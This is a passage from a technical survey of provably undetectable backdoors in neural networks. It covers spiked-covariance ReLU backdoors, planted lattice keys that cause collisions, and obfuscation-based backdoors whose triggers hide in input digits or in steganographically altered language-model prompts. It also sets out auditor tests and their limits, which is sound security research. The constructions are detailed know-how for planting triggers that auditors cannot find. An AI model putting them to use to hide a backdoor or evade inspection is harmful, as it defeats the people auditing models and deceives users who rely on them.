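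### A ReLU version based on sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network whose features are ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩). The network averages its m features and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker hides a direction in which the first-layer weights vary slightly more than they should.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. In sparse PCA, the direction of interest involves only a few coordinates. The detection problem is to decide whether n vectors in d dimensions come from

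N(0, I) or N(0, I + θνν^T),

where ν is an unknown vector of length 1 with only k non-zero entries. The first distribution is the standard Gaussian. The second has variance 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every perpendicular direction, and statisticians call it the spiked covariance model.

The attacker draws the first-layer weights from the spiked distribution and triggers the backdoor by adding λν to the input, which makes the inner products vary more from unit to unit. Because a ReLU sets negative values to zero, this wider spread raises the average feature, which is about 0.40σ when the inner products have standard deviation σ. For example, with θ = 0.5, λ = 4 and an input of length 1 that is nearly orthogonal to ν, adding λν raises σ from 1 to √(1 + 16 × 1.5) = 5 and the average from 0.40 to 2.0, well above any sensible threshold. The backdoor can change the output only from −1 to +1.

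This classifier is only an illustration, because the average is close to 0.40 for any honest input of length 1, so the threshold barely distinguishes between such inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a network could be a starting point for further training.

Whether the spike stays hidden depends on both θ and k. If the key's entries are equal in size, the weights at each coordinate in the key have variance 1 + θ/k. With n = 10,000 units, θ = 0.5 and k = 100, that variance is 1.005. An estimate from 10,000 weights is typically off by 0.014, so the difference from 1 is too small to notice by checking one coordinate at a time. If the key had only 5 coordinates, the variance at each would be 1.1, and the same check would reveal them. Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, show that the best known efficient algorithms need θ to be at least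 about k/√n when k is at most about √n. An exhaustive search can detect a much weaker spike, with θ around √(k/n). For k = 100 and n = 10,000, these limits are about 1 and 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors, so θ must stay below about 1 to keep the backdoor hidden from the efficient algorithms.

Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption is too broad because it covers any constant θ and any key of up to √d coordinates. With a key of k = 5 coordinates and 10,000 units, θ would have to be below about 0.05 for the assumption to hold. Their construction requires λ to exceed 1/θ, so the trigger's length would have to be more than 20. An attacker who changes fewer coordinates has to change them by more.

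### Planted clique and the weaker guarantee

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from a problem about networks of acquaintances. Suppose there are N people, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. A clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else, and the largest to arise by chance has about 2 log₂ N members. Someone may then plant a clique by picking K people at random and introducing them all to one another. The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened when K is well below √N. For N = 10,000, the largest natural clique has about 26 members and √N is 100. A planted clique of 50 is therefore far too large to have arisen by chance, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect it.

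Brennan and Bresler turn a planted clique problem into a sparse PCA problem. The table of who knows whom resembles a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and a clique corresponds to a small group of coordinates that share the spike. They also show that for very sparse spikes, the hardness result still holds even if cliques somewhat smaller than √N are easy to find. But the planted clique conjecture is about randomly generated graphs, so it isn't linked to the hardest cases of a problem, as the assumption behind the cosine backdoor is.

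The ReLU backdoor's guarantee is also weaker than Goldwasser and colleagues' own definition, which requires an efficient auditor's advantage to be negligible. The sparse PCA assumption, as Choudhary and colleagues state it, makes that advantage only o(1), meaning that it tends to zero but possibly very slowly.

An auditor can run a simple test by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In an honest network with 10,000 units and 10,000 inputs, the total is about 100 million, give or take 14,000. A spike with θ = 0.5 adds 5,000, which gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.14. The added amount and the random variation grow at the same rate when the numbers of units and inputs grow together, so the attacker has to reduce θ in larger networks to make this advantage disappear. Gaussian pancakes barely change the total, since their variance along the key is almost exactly 1.

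### What one triggered input gives away

Both backdoors add the same vector to every input, so a customer who buys one cleaned profile from Snoogle can recover the key by subtracting the original profile. If the bank obtained both versions of one application to a cosine classifier, it could prove that an otherwise undetectable backdoor is there. It would compute the inner product of the difference between the two versions with every g_i. In an honest network, about 2% of these products would lie within 0.01 of a half-integer by chance, while in a backdoored one practically all of them could.

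### Outsiders can do better than the key

A more basic weakness of the cosine backdoor is that the key gives its holder little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples the key provides with the best ones an efficient outsider can find. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that the cosine backdoor's strength is below 1, so someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

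A short calculation, made here and not taken from their paper, suggests why. Suppose an outsider shifts an input by a distance r in a random direction. The shift's inner product with each g_i is then roughly Gaussian with standard deviation r, and the expected cosine of the resulting turn is

exp(−2π²r²).

On average, each feature shrinks by this factor, which is 0.82 for r = 0.1, 0.29 for r = 0.25, 0.007 for r = 0.5 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for r = 1. Since every feature shrinks by about the same factor, the average score does too, whatever the last layer's weights are. Positive and negative scores therefore almost cancel after random shifts of length 1, and about half of these shifts should flip the answer. An outsider who can query the classifier needs only a few attempts to flip the answer with a shift of length 1, while the key uses a shift of length 20. The outsider can also confine the shift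 to 100 coordinates, as the key does.

This changes the comparison with natural adversarial examples, which Goldwasser and colleagues put at a distance of about √d. That figure comes from general results about how far a random input can be from the boundary of any classifier, and particular classifiers can have adversarial examples much closer than that. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples. By the calculation above, the cosine network cannot resist them at a distance of 1, even if its last layer comes from a method designed for robustness.

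Other parameters do not help the attacker much. Smaller first-layer weights lengthen the outsider's shift and the key by the same factor. A smaller γ shortens only the key. Gupte and colleagues prove hardness for γ slightly above √(log n) under a stronger assumption about LWE, but below √(log n) the variance test becomes efficient. The key's length therefore has to grow with the size of the hidden problem, while the outsider's shift stays at about 1. The key is still reliable, because one fixed shift flips nearly every input at the first attempt, which could matter to a loan applicant who can apply only once.

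The ReLU backdoor has a similar problem, again according to this report's own calculation. In the example above, adding the key with λ = 4 raised the average feature to 2.0. Adding any other vector of length 4 that is roughly perpendicular to the input raises it to about 1.6, because the input gets longer. Multiplying the input by 5, which is also a change of length 4, raises it to the same 2.0. Neither of these changes requires the key, but a bank could block both by rescaling every input to length 1. The key would then still raise the average from 0.40 to about 0.48, far more than the variation among ordinary inputs.

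### Further training

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a signature backdoor can survive gradient descent, but they leave open whether the two backdoors in random weights can. If a client retrains only the last layer of the cosine network, the backdoor survives, because the key negates the features themselves, so the new score still changes sign. Training that also changes the first layer is more likely to break the backdoor, because it can move the inner products away from the half-integers.

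The formula for random shifts gives a rough estimate of how fragile these backdoors are. If a client adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every first-layer weight, each inner product with a key of length 20 moves by about 0.4, and the negated features shrink on average to 4% of their former size. The key then works hardly better than a random shift, while an ordinary input of length 1 loses less than 1% of its score. This does not show what fine-tuning would do, because gradient descent doesn't change weights at random, but the backdoor has no protection comparable to the three-copy network's.

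Both theorems also depend on knowing exactly how honest first-layer weights are distributed. That is easy for an untrained layer, but not for the layers of most modern networks, which are trained. A backdoor is also harder to build in a deeper network because its signal must pass through all the later layers to reach the output.

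## Backdoors that unlimited computation can barely detect

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the problem of depth with a key that, when added to an input, changes every number in it but barely changes the first layer's output. The later layers therefore also produce almost the same result. The planted weights are so close to honest ones that even an auditor with unlimited computing power learns little from a single model.

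The holder of this key can make a large change to an input without affecting the network's output, whereas Snoogle used its key to flip the decision on a loan application with a tiny change.

### Large changes that leave the output alone

Researchers call the usual adversarial examples sensitivity-based, because a change that should not matter alters the network's output. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct answer changes but the network's output stays the same. For instance, someone might redraw a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, while the network still classifies it as a 3. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both kinds using an oracle, such as a person who knows the right answer.

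Protecting a network against one kind can expose it to the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed what people saw in images while keeping the alterations within the limit a robust model was supposed to tolerate. The model's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand.

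Bogdanov and colleagues use a simpler definition with no oracle. Two different inputs x and x′, both lists of whole numbers, form a δ-collision for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars stand for ordinary length. Collisions matter most for embedding models, which turn a picture or a record into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. A system that compares these lists to decide whether two records match would treat the original and the altered version as the same. But without an oracle, a collision is not always a mistake. If the altered picture still shows the same boot, the network is right to give it nearly the same output.

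### Backdoor strength

The key is a list z of n signs, each +1 or −1, and the key holder triggers the backdoor by replacing x with x + z. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as

(smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance between x and x + z, over all x).

For example, if the key always keeps the two outputs within 0.001 of each other and no efficient outsider can find a pair closer than 0.5, the strength is 500. The outsider has the easier task, because they may choose any pair of inputs, while the key has to work on every input. The cosine backdoor's strength is below 1.

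An outsider with unlimited time could find z by trying every list of signs, so the strength can exceed 1 only if the outsider's computation is limited. By the theorem, though, even unlimited computation would hardly help the outsider decide whether the trainer planted a key.

### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
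- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

Random-feature models meet the first constraint, as do systems that use a random matrix to compress data before learning from it. Most modern networks don't meet it, because they train their first layer. The second constraint excludes the standard ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to 0, but allows the leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small number such as 0.01. It also excludes later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, because they map some different points to the same point. An ordinary classifier, which reduces hundreds of numbers to ten categories, therefore fails the constraint, while an embedding model can satisfy it. Digital images meet the third constraint, since their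 pixel values usually run from 0 to 255.

Each part of the proof needs only some of these conditions. The first constraint alone makes the planted weights hard to recognise. The key works as long as the later layers do not stretch distances too much. The limit on shrinking and the whole-number inputs matter only for the proof that outsiders cannot find collisions. With a ten-way classifier on top of the embedding, the key would still work, but two different pictures of boots might collide even without the key.

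### Planting the key

The trainer first picks z by tossing a fair coin for each sign. The trainer then draws each row of A as n Gaussian numbers that nearly cancel when multiplied by the signs in z and added. For example, the row (0.9, −0.4, 1.2, 0.7) and the signs (+1, +1, −1, +1) give 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. In a row drawn without the backdoor, the sum is typically about √n in size. The trainer requires it to be at most κ√n, for a very small κ.

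Bogdanov and colleagues draw the sum first, from a narrow range around zero, and then draw the rest of the row to fit it, because drawing rows at random until one passed would take far too long. Since Az is nearly zero, A(x + z) nearly equals Ax for every x.

This is hard to detect because honest matrices have such keys too. There are 2^n lists of signs, and a given list passes the test for all m rows with probability about (0.8κ)^m. An honest matrix should therefore have at least one key until κ falls to about 2^(−n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this threshold is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). A trainer who plants a key at this level adds nothing unusual to the matrix, and differs from an honest trainer mainly in knowing one of the keys.

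### Counting the solutions

The planted matrices do not have exactly the honest distribution, because starting from z makes matrices with many solutions more likely. Bogdanov and colleagues show that planting produces a matrix A with a probability density equal to the honest density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where N(A) is the number of solutions A has and E[N] is the average number of solutions.

Suppose half of all honest matrices had 90 solutions and the other half had 110. The planting procedure would produce a matrix from the first group 45% of the time and from the second 55% of the time. The total variation distance would be 0.05, so even an auditor who could count every solution would have an advantage of only 0.05. If every matrix had exactly 100 solutions, the distance would be zero.

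The proof therefore has to show that N(A) varies little from matrix to matrix. It uses the inequality

distance ≤ √(½ ln(E[N²] / E[N]²)).

In the example, E[N²] is 10,100 and E[N]² is 10,000, so the bound is 0.07, a little above the true distance of 0.05.

To calculate E[N²], Bogdanov and colleagues consider all pairs of sign lists. If the two lists in a pair were unrelated, the chance that both are solutions would be the product of their separate chances. If their inner product divided by n is ρ, the true chance is larger by a factor of at most

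(1 − ρ²)^(−m/2).

For two random sign lists, ρ² averages 1/n, so this factor is typically about 1 + m/(2n). The inequality then gives a distance of order √(m/n). Pairs of nearly identical lists have a much larger factor, but they are so rare that they contribute little unless κ is too small. Most of the variation comes from the enormous number of almost perpendicular pairs, even though each pair is only weakly related. The full proof adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

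Older cryptographic constructions with planted keys mostly avoid this problem because they use modular arithmetic. In some of them, every instance has exactly the same number of solutions. A neural network works with real numbers, so similar inputs have similar outputs and the number of solutions varies.

The bound on the statistical distance between honest and backdoored matrices also applies to the finished networks. The rest of the training may depend on A but never uses z, so it cannot make honest and backdoored models easier to tell apart. If honest models are 99% accurate on average, backdoored models have an average accuracy of at least 99% minus that distance.

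### A test that an auditor can run

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly the best possible for their construction. They use the sum of squared first-layer weights, which can also reveal the ReLU backdoor. In an honest layer, each row contributes about n to this sum, of which about 1 comes from the direction of z. In a backdoored layer, the contribution from that direction is almost entirely missing, so the sum is about m lower.

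With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total should be about 1,000,000. The backdoor lowers it by 100, but it varies by about 1,400 in either direction by chance, so the test has an advantage of about 0.03 on one model. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, no test can have an advantage greater than √(m/n), which is 0.1 here, however long it runs.

The theorem concerns a single model, but the construction gives some indication of what an auditor could learn from many models by the same trainer. If each model has a fresh first layer and key, the auditor can add up the shortfalls across models. At the sizes above, about 2,200 models would be enough to distinguish "all backdoored" from "all clean" with a 5% chance of error in either case. If the trainer backdoored only one model in ten, the auditor would need about a hundred times as many models and still would not know which ones were backdoored.

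The test also requires the auditor to know very precisely how honest weights should vary. The shortfall is only one part in n, so with 10,000 inputs, an honest supplier whose random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.99995 instead of 1 looks just as suspicious.

If the trainer uses the same first layer in every model, the auditor learns nothing new about that layer from additional models. Using new layers with the same key would be a serious mistake, because all the rows of all the layers would be nearly perpendicular to z. After slightly more than n/m models, about 100 in this example, the auditor could stack the layers into one matrix and find z by ordinary linear algebra. A stack of honest layers would have no direction nearly perpendicular to all its rows.

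As with the cosine backdoor, a single input and its triggered version also reveal the key.

### Why outsiders cannot find collisions

If an outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the two must already be close after the first layer, because the later layers cannot shrink distances much. Their difference is a list of bounded whole numbers, not all zero, that A sends almost to zero. Finding such a list has to be hard for the key to be protected.

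Anyone who has seen a matrix with more columns than rows can easily calculate a nonzero vector that the matrix sends exactly to zero, even if the matrix is random. This does not contradict the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, which states that a suitably scaled random Gaussian matrix approximately preserves the lengths of any fixed set of vectors that is not too large. The lemma applies only to vectors chosen before the matrix.

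Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, studied the case where the vector must consist of whole numbers between −B and B. The outsider could easily meet the range condition alone by shrinking the vector, or the whole-number condition alone by enlarging it until rounding made hardly any difference. When both conditions apply, the best vectors that exist are far better than any that anyone knows how to find efficiently. The best vectors shrink in length by a factor of about (2B + 1)^(−n/m) relative to ordinary ones, while the best known efficient algorithms achieve only about √(m/n)/B. For n = 10,000, m = 100 and B = 1, these factors are about 10^(−48) and 0.1.

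One of those algorithms, Cool, adds or subtracts the columns of the matrix one at a time, choosing whichever keeps the running total shorter. When B is larger, it starts with coefficients of B and −B and gradually halves them, which improves the result by a factor of B. Another, KernelRound, takes a random vector that the matrix sends to zero and rounds its entries.

The main evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better comes from CLWE, the same problem that hides the cosine backdoor. With s as the secret and e_j as the small errors, each CLWE sample pairs a known vector a_j with the number

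b_j = ⟨s, a_j⟩ + e_j (mod 1).

Let the vectors a_j be the columns of A, and suppose an algorithm finds a list x of small whole numbers for which Ax is nearly zero. Multiplying each b_j by x_j and adding the results gives

⟨s, Ax⟩ + ⟨e, x⟩ (mod 1).

Both terms are small, so the sum is close to a whole number. If the b_j were random, the sum's fractional part could be anything between 0 and 1. Anyone who could find such an x could therefore solve CLWE, and with it the lattice problems that CLWE's hardness is based on. The coefficients have to be whole numbers because multiplying a remainder by a fraction does not give a well-defined remainder.

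Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, derive similar results directly from lattice problems. They also consider the single-row case, where the task is to split n numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. In 1982 Karmarkar and Karp published a method that repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. It reaches an imbalance of about 2^(−c·log² n) for some constant c, while the best possible is around 2^(−n). Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that no efficient method can get much below 2^(−log³ n) if lattice problems are as hard as the best known algorithms suggest. These results concern lattices without special algebraic structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new quantum attack does not improve on earlier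 attacks against such lattices.

The hardness results apply to honest matrices, but the outsider has a backdoored one. A small total variation distance between the two is not enough to extend the results to backdoored matrices. If the distance is 0.1, there could be an algorithm that finds collisions in 10% of backdoored models and in no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out by using the second-moment calculation, which gives a stronger measure of closeness. If an algorithm succeeds on a fraction p of backdoored models, it succeeds on at least about p² of honest ones. Success on 10% of backdoored models would therefore imply success on at least about 1% of honest ones, which contradicts the hardness assumption.

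### How the strength depends on depth

The strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), but the later layers reduce the amount that the theorem can guarantee. For a network of d layers with leaky ReLUs, Bogdanov and colleagues prove a strength of about

α^d × 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × γ^(d−1)),

leaving out constants and a small power of m. Here α is the number by which the leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs. Each later layer stretches some directions more than others, and γ is the largest allowed ratio between the most and the least stretched.

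With n = 10,000 and m = 100, a network that leaves distances unchanged after the first layer has a guaranteed strength of about 10^27. With ten layers and α = 0.01, the ReLUs alone reduce this by a factor of 10^20, to about 13 million, and γ = 2 reduces it further to about 25,000. The key may be just as effective in the deeper network. The guarantee falls because the proof must cover the worst case, in which the later layers help an outsider by shrinking distances as much as they can.

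Raising n/m makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect, but the first layer then has to compress the input more and may lose information that the rest of the network needs.

### The clothing demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues built one such network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The frozen first layer reduces each picture from 784 pixels (28 × 28) to 256 numbers. A penalty during training kept the later layers from stretching some directions much more than others. A linear classifier trained on the resulting embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can still learn something useful under these constraints.

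Changing each pixel by one grey level would be almost invisible, so they added a scaled-up version of z. To keep the pixel values within range, they first made the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an altered ankle boot's embedding is much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's embedding is.

This shows that the key works, but it is a mild example of an invariance-based failure. The key holder cannot choose how the altered picture looks, because z is a fixed random pattern of signs. Adding z covers the boot with noise but does not turn it into a shirt. A person would probably still see a boot, in which case the network's answer is correct. A random pattern of the same size would be a better comparison than a second boot, since it would normally change the output greatly in a network with an honest first layer.

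The theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. The bound on the distance is about √(256/784) = 0.57, before constants and the logarithmic factor, and an auditor with an advantage of 0.57 would be right 79% of the time. The guaranteed strength is also negligible, because n/m is only about 3 and 2^(n/m)/√(nm) is therefore about 8/448 = 0.02. By the calculation above, the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16 on one such model, and about 66 independently made models would be enough to reach a 5% error rate.

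### Searching for collisions

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in single matrices with 100 columns and compared them with the best vectors that three algorithms found. The first algorithm picks the shortest column. They ran the other two, Cool and KernelRound, 100 times each and kept the best result from each. The table gives the length of Az for the planted key and for each algorithm's best vector.

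| Rows (m) | Planted key | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The shortest of 100 columns of ten standard Gaussian numbers should have a length of about 1.5, so these lengths appear to be rescaled and only their ratios matter. With ten rows, the planted key beats the best search by a factor of about 190 million. Bogdanov and colleagues searched only for vectors with entries of −1, 0 and 1. They expect that allowing whole numbers up to B would help an outsider by at most a factor of B. For B = 128, the planted key would still be ahead by a factor of more than a million.

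However, these keys are far smaller than the theorem allows. They correspond to κ of about 10⁻⁹, while the theorem covers κ only down to about 2^(−n/m), which is 0.001 for ten rows, 0.03 for twenty and 0.1 for thirty. By simple proportion, planting at those levels would reduce the key's lead over Cool to factors of about 190, 11 and 4.

At 10⁻⁹, the backdoor is no longer statistically hidden. The expected number of solutions in an honest matrix with ten rows is about 10^(−61), so an auditor who could try all 2^100 lists of signs would find the planted solution and know it was not there by chance. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such keys may still be undetectable to efficient auditors. Nobody has proved that they are, but if so, the backdoor would have the same kind of guarantee as the cosine backdoor.

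The three algorithms in the table are also a poor test of that suggestion because, unlike lattice reduction, they do not benefit when the planted solution is unusually good. The LLL lattice reduction algorithm looks for short vectors in a lattice, and a very small κ makes the planted vector easier to find. Bogdanov and colleagues ran LLL on matrices with up to 50 columns and 0.3 times as many rows, and it failed to find the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices, but an auditor can reduce those errors by using more digits of precision.

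They also ran a standard test for Gaussian data on the rows of a backdoored matrix, and every row passed. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden, because the test measures only the spread of the numbers within a row. The backdoor barely affects that spread, but it shows up when the numbers are combined with the right signs.

### Proving who trained a model

A trainer who plants the key z can also use it honestly, to prove later that the model is theirs. Without needing access to the weights, a checker runs the model on the all-zero list and on z, and accepts if the outputs are nearly equal. If lattice problems are hard, nobody can produce a list that passes from the model alone, even with all its weights.

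Ngo and colleagues' watermark also lets an owner prove a claim, but it relies on a separate verifier that a thief can leave behind. Here the evidence is in the first layer, which the model cannot work without. But the proof can be used only once, because anyone who has seen z can repeat it. Bogdanov and colleagues propose to solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, in which the owner convinces a checker that they know a suitable z without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because checking z is so simple.

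The theorem protects the owner against forgery but does not guarantee that the proof will survive changes to the model. A thief who adds a little random noise to the first layer would shift every entry of Az by about √n times the size of the noise. With n = 10,000 and noise of 0.01, each entry would move from nearly 0 to about 1, compared with about 100 for a random list of signs. A checker could still recognise the key by accepting less exact matches, but this would remove the margin that makes forgery so difficult, since the best search algorithms can already bring the entries down to several units at these sizes.

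## Obfuscated networks and triggers that cannot be found

Kalavasis and colleagues can hide a backdoor in a network trained by any method, without needing a layer of untrained random weights. Their attacker adds a secret check to the finished network, then rewrites the whole network using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) so that nobody can make sense of it. The theorem holds only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks this way too. Draguns and colleagues don't use obfuscation. They make only the trigger impossible to find, so a careful reader of the weights could still find the check.

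### Two programs with the same behaviour

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that a user could not learn by running it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) recounts in *Obfuscation*. The proof relies on giving the program its own code as an input, which only someone who has the code can do. Since then, cryptographers have aimed for a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

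Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and also owns a home or has a guarantor. With A, B and C standing for these three facts, a programmer could write the rule as

A and (B or C)

or as

(A and B) or (A and C).

Both versions approve the same three of the eight possible combinations. The shorter version uses two logic gates and the longer one uses three, so the programmer adds an idle gate to the shorter one to make them the same size. An iO scheme takes either version and returns a scrambled circuit, and no efficient auditor can tell which version the circuit came from.

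*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a perfect but impractically slow way to do this. The obfuscator goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. Both versions of the loan rule then produce the same file, so no one can tell from the file which one the programmer wrote. The file still reveals the rule itself, because iO hides only how someone wrote a program. iO is also not guaranteed to hide a password that every short circuit for the same function would give away.

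### Why obfuscation alone is not enough

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered using obfuscation to hide their signature backdoor from readers of the weights, but concluded that iO's guarantee is too weak. It covers only programs that agree on every input, and a backdoored classifier disagrees with the original on triggered inputs, even if those inputs are impossible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

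Kalavasis and colleagues point out that Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had already combined iO with signatures in 2021. The 2021 model answers correctly on its training data and wrongly everywhere else, yet no efficient algorithm can tell it from a model that generalises well. A bank that tested such a model on new labelled applications would detect the problem immediately, because the model would get them all wrong.

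### From network to circuit and back

iO applies to circuits of logic gates. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore convert the network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. The attacker follows the same steps but adds the backdoor just before obfuscating.

To turn a network into a circuit, the construction cuts each input, a number between 0 and 1, to its first k binary digits. It then writes out the logic gates that a computer already uses to do the network's arithmetic. Cutting the inputs changes the output by at most L/2^k, where L limits how fast the output can change with the input. With L = 100 and k = 20, the error is below 0.0001.

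Converting a circuit back into a ReLU network is harder. A ReLU unit can imitate a logic gate, since ReLU(A + B − 1) computes "A and B" when A and B are bits. But the network first has to extract the binary digits of its inputs, which can jump, for example from 0.0111… just below one half to 0.1000… at one half. A ReLU network is continuous, so close to such a jump it produces digits that are neither 0 nor 1. The conversion therefore uses 2n + 1 copies of the circuit, where n is the number of inputs, and shifts the inputs of each copy by a slightly different amount. More than half of the copies then get every digit right, and the network outputs the median of all the answers. A loan form with 10 entries needs 21 copies of the circuit, and a CIFAR-10 picture needs 6,145.

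This step relies on similar inputs having similar outputs, which a triggered input violates by design. The key holder can avoid this problem by choosing values for which nearly all the copies read the same digits.

Converting the circuit back into a network gives an auditor no new information, because anyone can do it. An auditor who could tell the finished networks apart could also tell the obfuscated circuits apart by converting them first. Real-valued inputs, which can break a signature verifier rewritten as a ReLU network, therefore do not help detect this backdoor.

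### A check that no input can pass

The backdoored circuit contains the original circuit C, another circuit Ĉ that computes whatever the attacker wants, and a check that chooses between them. The check uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function G that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Here G stretches λ bits to 2λ. The attacker picks a secret seed s*, computes t = G(s*) and stores t in the circuit. For an input with main part x, seed bits s and signature bits σ, the circuit outputs

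Ĉ(x) if G(s) = t and σ is a valid signature of x, and C(x) otherwise.

The proof of undetectability uses an imaginary circuit that is the same except that t is a truly random string. G has only 2^λ seeds, so it can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) strings of length 2λ, or one in every 2^λ. With λ = 2, it can produce at most 4 of the 16 strings. With λ = 128, the chance that any seed produces a random t is at most about 3 × 10^(−39). So almost certainly no input passes the check in the imaginary circuit, and it gives the same answer as C on every input.

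The imaginary circuit and C compute the same function, so iO guarantees that no efficient auditor can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An efficient auditor also cannot distinguish the obfuscated imaginary circuit from the obfuscated backdoored one, because they differ only in where t came from. If an auditor could, anyone given a string of unknown origin could break the generator by building the circuit around that string, obfuscating it and giving it to the auditor. The advantage in telling backdoored circuits from clean ones is at most the sum of the advantages in these two comparisons, and both are negligible.

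Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an ordinary hard puzzle could not replace the generator. Suppose the attacker stored a logical formula in the circuit, and the trigger was a setting of its variables to true or false that satisfied the formula. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm solves it for every formula. But for any particular formula, there is an auditor with the solution built in. The attacker needs puzzles that are hard on average when drawn at random, and satisfiability is not known to provide them.

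iO covers only circuits of the same size, and the backdoored circuit is larger than C. The honest supplier therefore has to pad C with idle gates until it is as large as a circuit with a generator, a signature verifier and Ĉ. The published proof leaves this step out. For a loan classifier the padding is modest, because Ĉ can simply output "approve".

Every triggered input contains the seed, so without the signature, anyone who saw one such input could trigger the backdoor on others. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the black-box construction. The circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues define contains only the verification key, so reading it would not make signatures easier to forge. They nevertheless write that the network must be obfuscated for the backdoor to be non-replicable, because a reader could otherwise see the signing key.

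The attacker puts the seed and the signature in the low-order digits of the input. If the bank stores each entry with 32 binary digits and the attacker uses the last 16, an entry changes by at most 1/65,536 of its range, or about 15 on a loan of up to a million. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 digits, so the form would need 40 such entries, though pictures have more room. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the input would disable this version of the trigger, but expect that attackers could adapt it.

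### Hiding a seed in a prompt

A language model's input is text, which has no low-order digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume that the attacker has one function that hides a binary string in a prompt and another that extracts it. For example, they suggest using a list of words with common misspellings, where the correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1.

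The backdoored circuit contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It extracts the hidden string from every prompt and returns the malicious model's output if the string is the right seed. The proof is the same as for classifiers, and conversion is simpler because text is already made of discrete symbols.

The theorem assumes the steganographic function, and the misspelling code would be a poor choice for it in practice. A 128-bit seed needs 128 words from the list, and about half would be misspelled. Kalavasis and colleagues note that correcting the prompt's spelling with another language model would also erase the seed. This version has no signature, because a prompt does not divide naturally into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature. Anyone who sees a triggered prompt can therefore extract the seed and reuse it.

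The padding also adds more overhead here. If the malicious model is a separate network as large as the honest one, every honest supplier has to ship a circuit about twice as large as it needs. An attacker could reduce this overhead by letting the two models share most of their gates.

### Refusing obfuscated networks

An auditor can stop this attack completely by refusing all obfuscated networks, which are recognizable because many copies of a scrambled logic circuit look nothing like the product of gradient descent. But this also rejects obfuscated networks that have no backdoor, so the harm to honest suppliers depends on how many of them have a good reason to obfuscate their networks.

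Kalavasis and colleagues argue that AI companies have strong reasons to obfuscate their models. These companies often keep the weights of their best models secret and only let customers send queries. If a company could obfuscate a model well enough, it could let customers run the model themselves, which would save it the cost of running the model for them and reveal no more than the model's answers already do. Software companies do something similar when they distribute machine code without the source code, as Microsoft does with Office.

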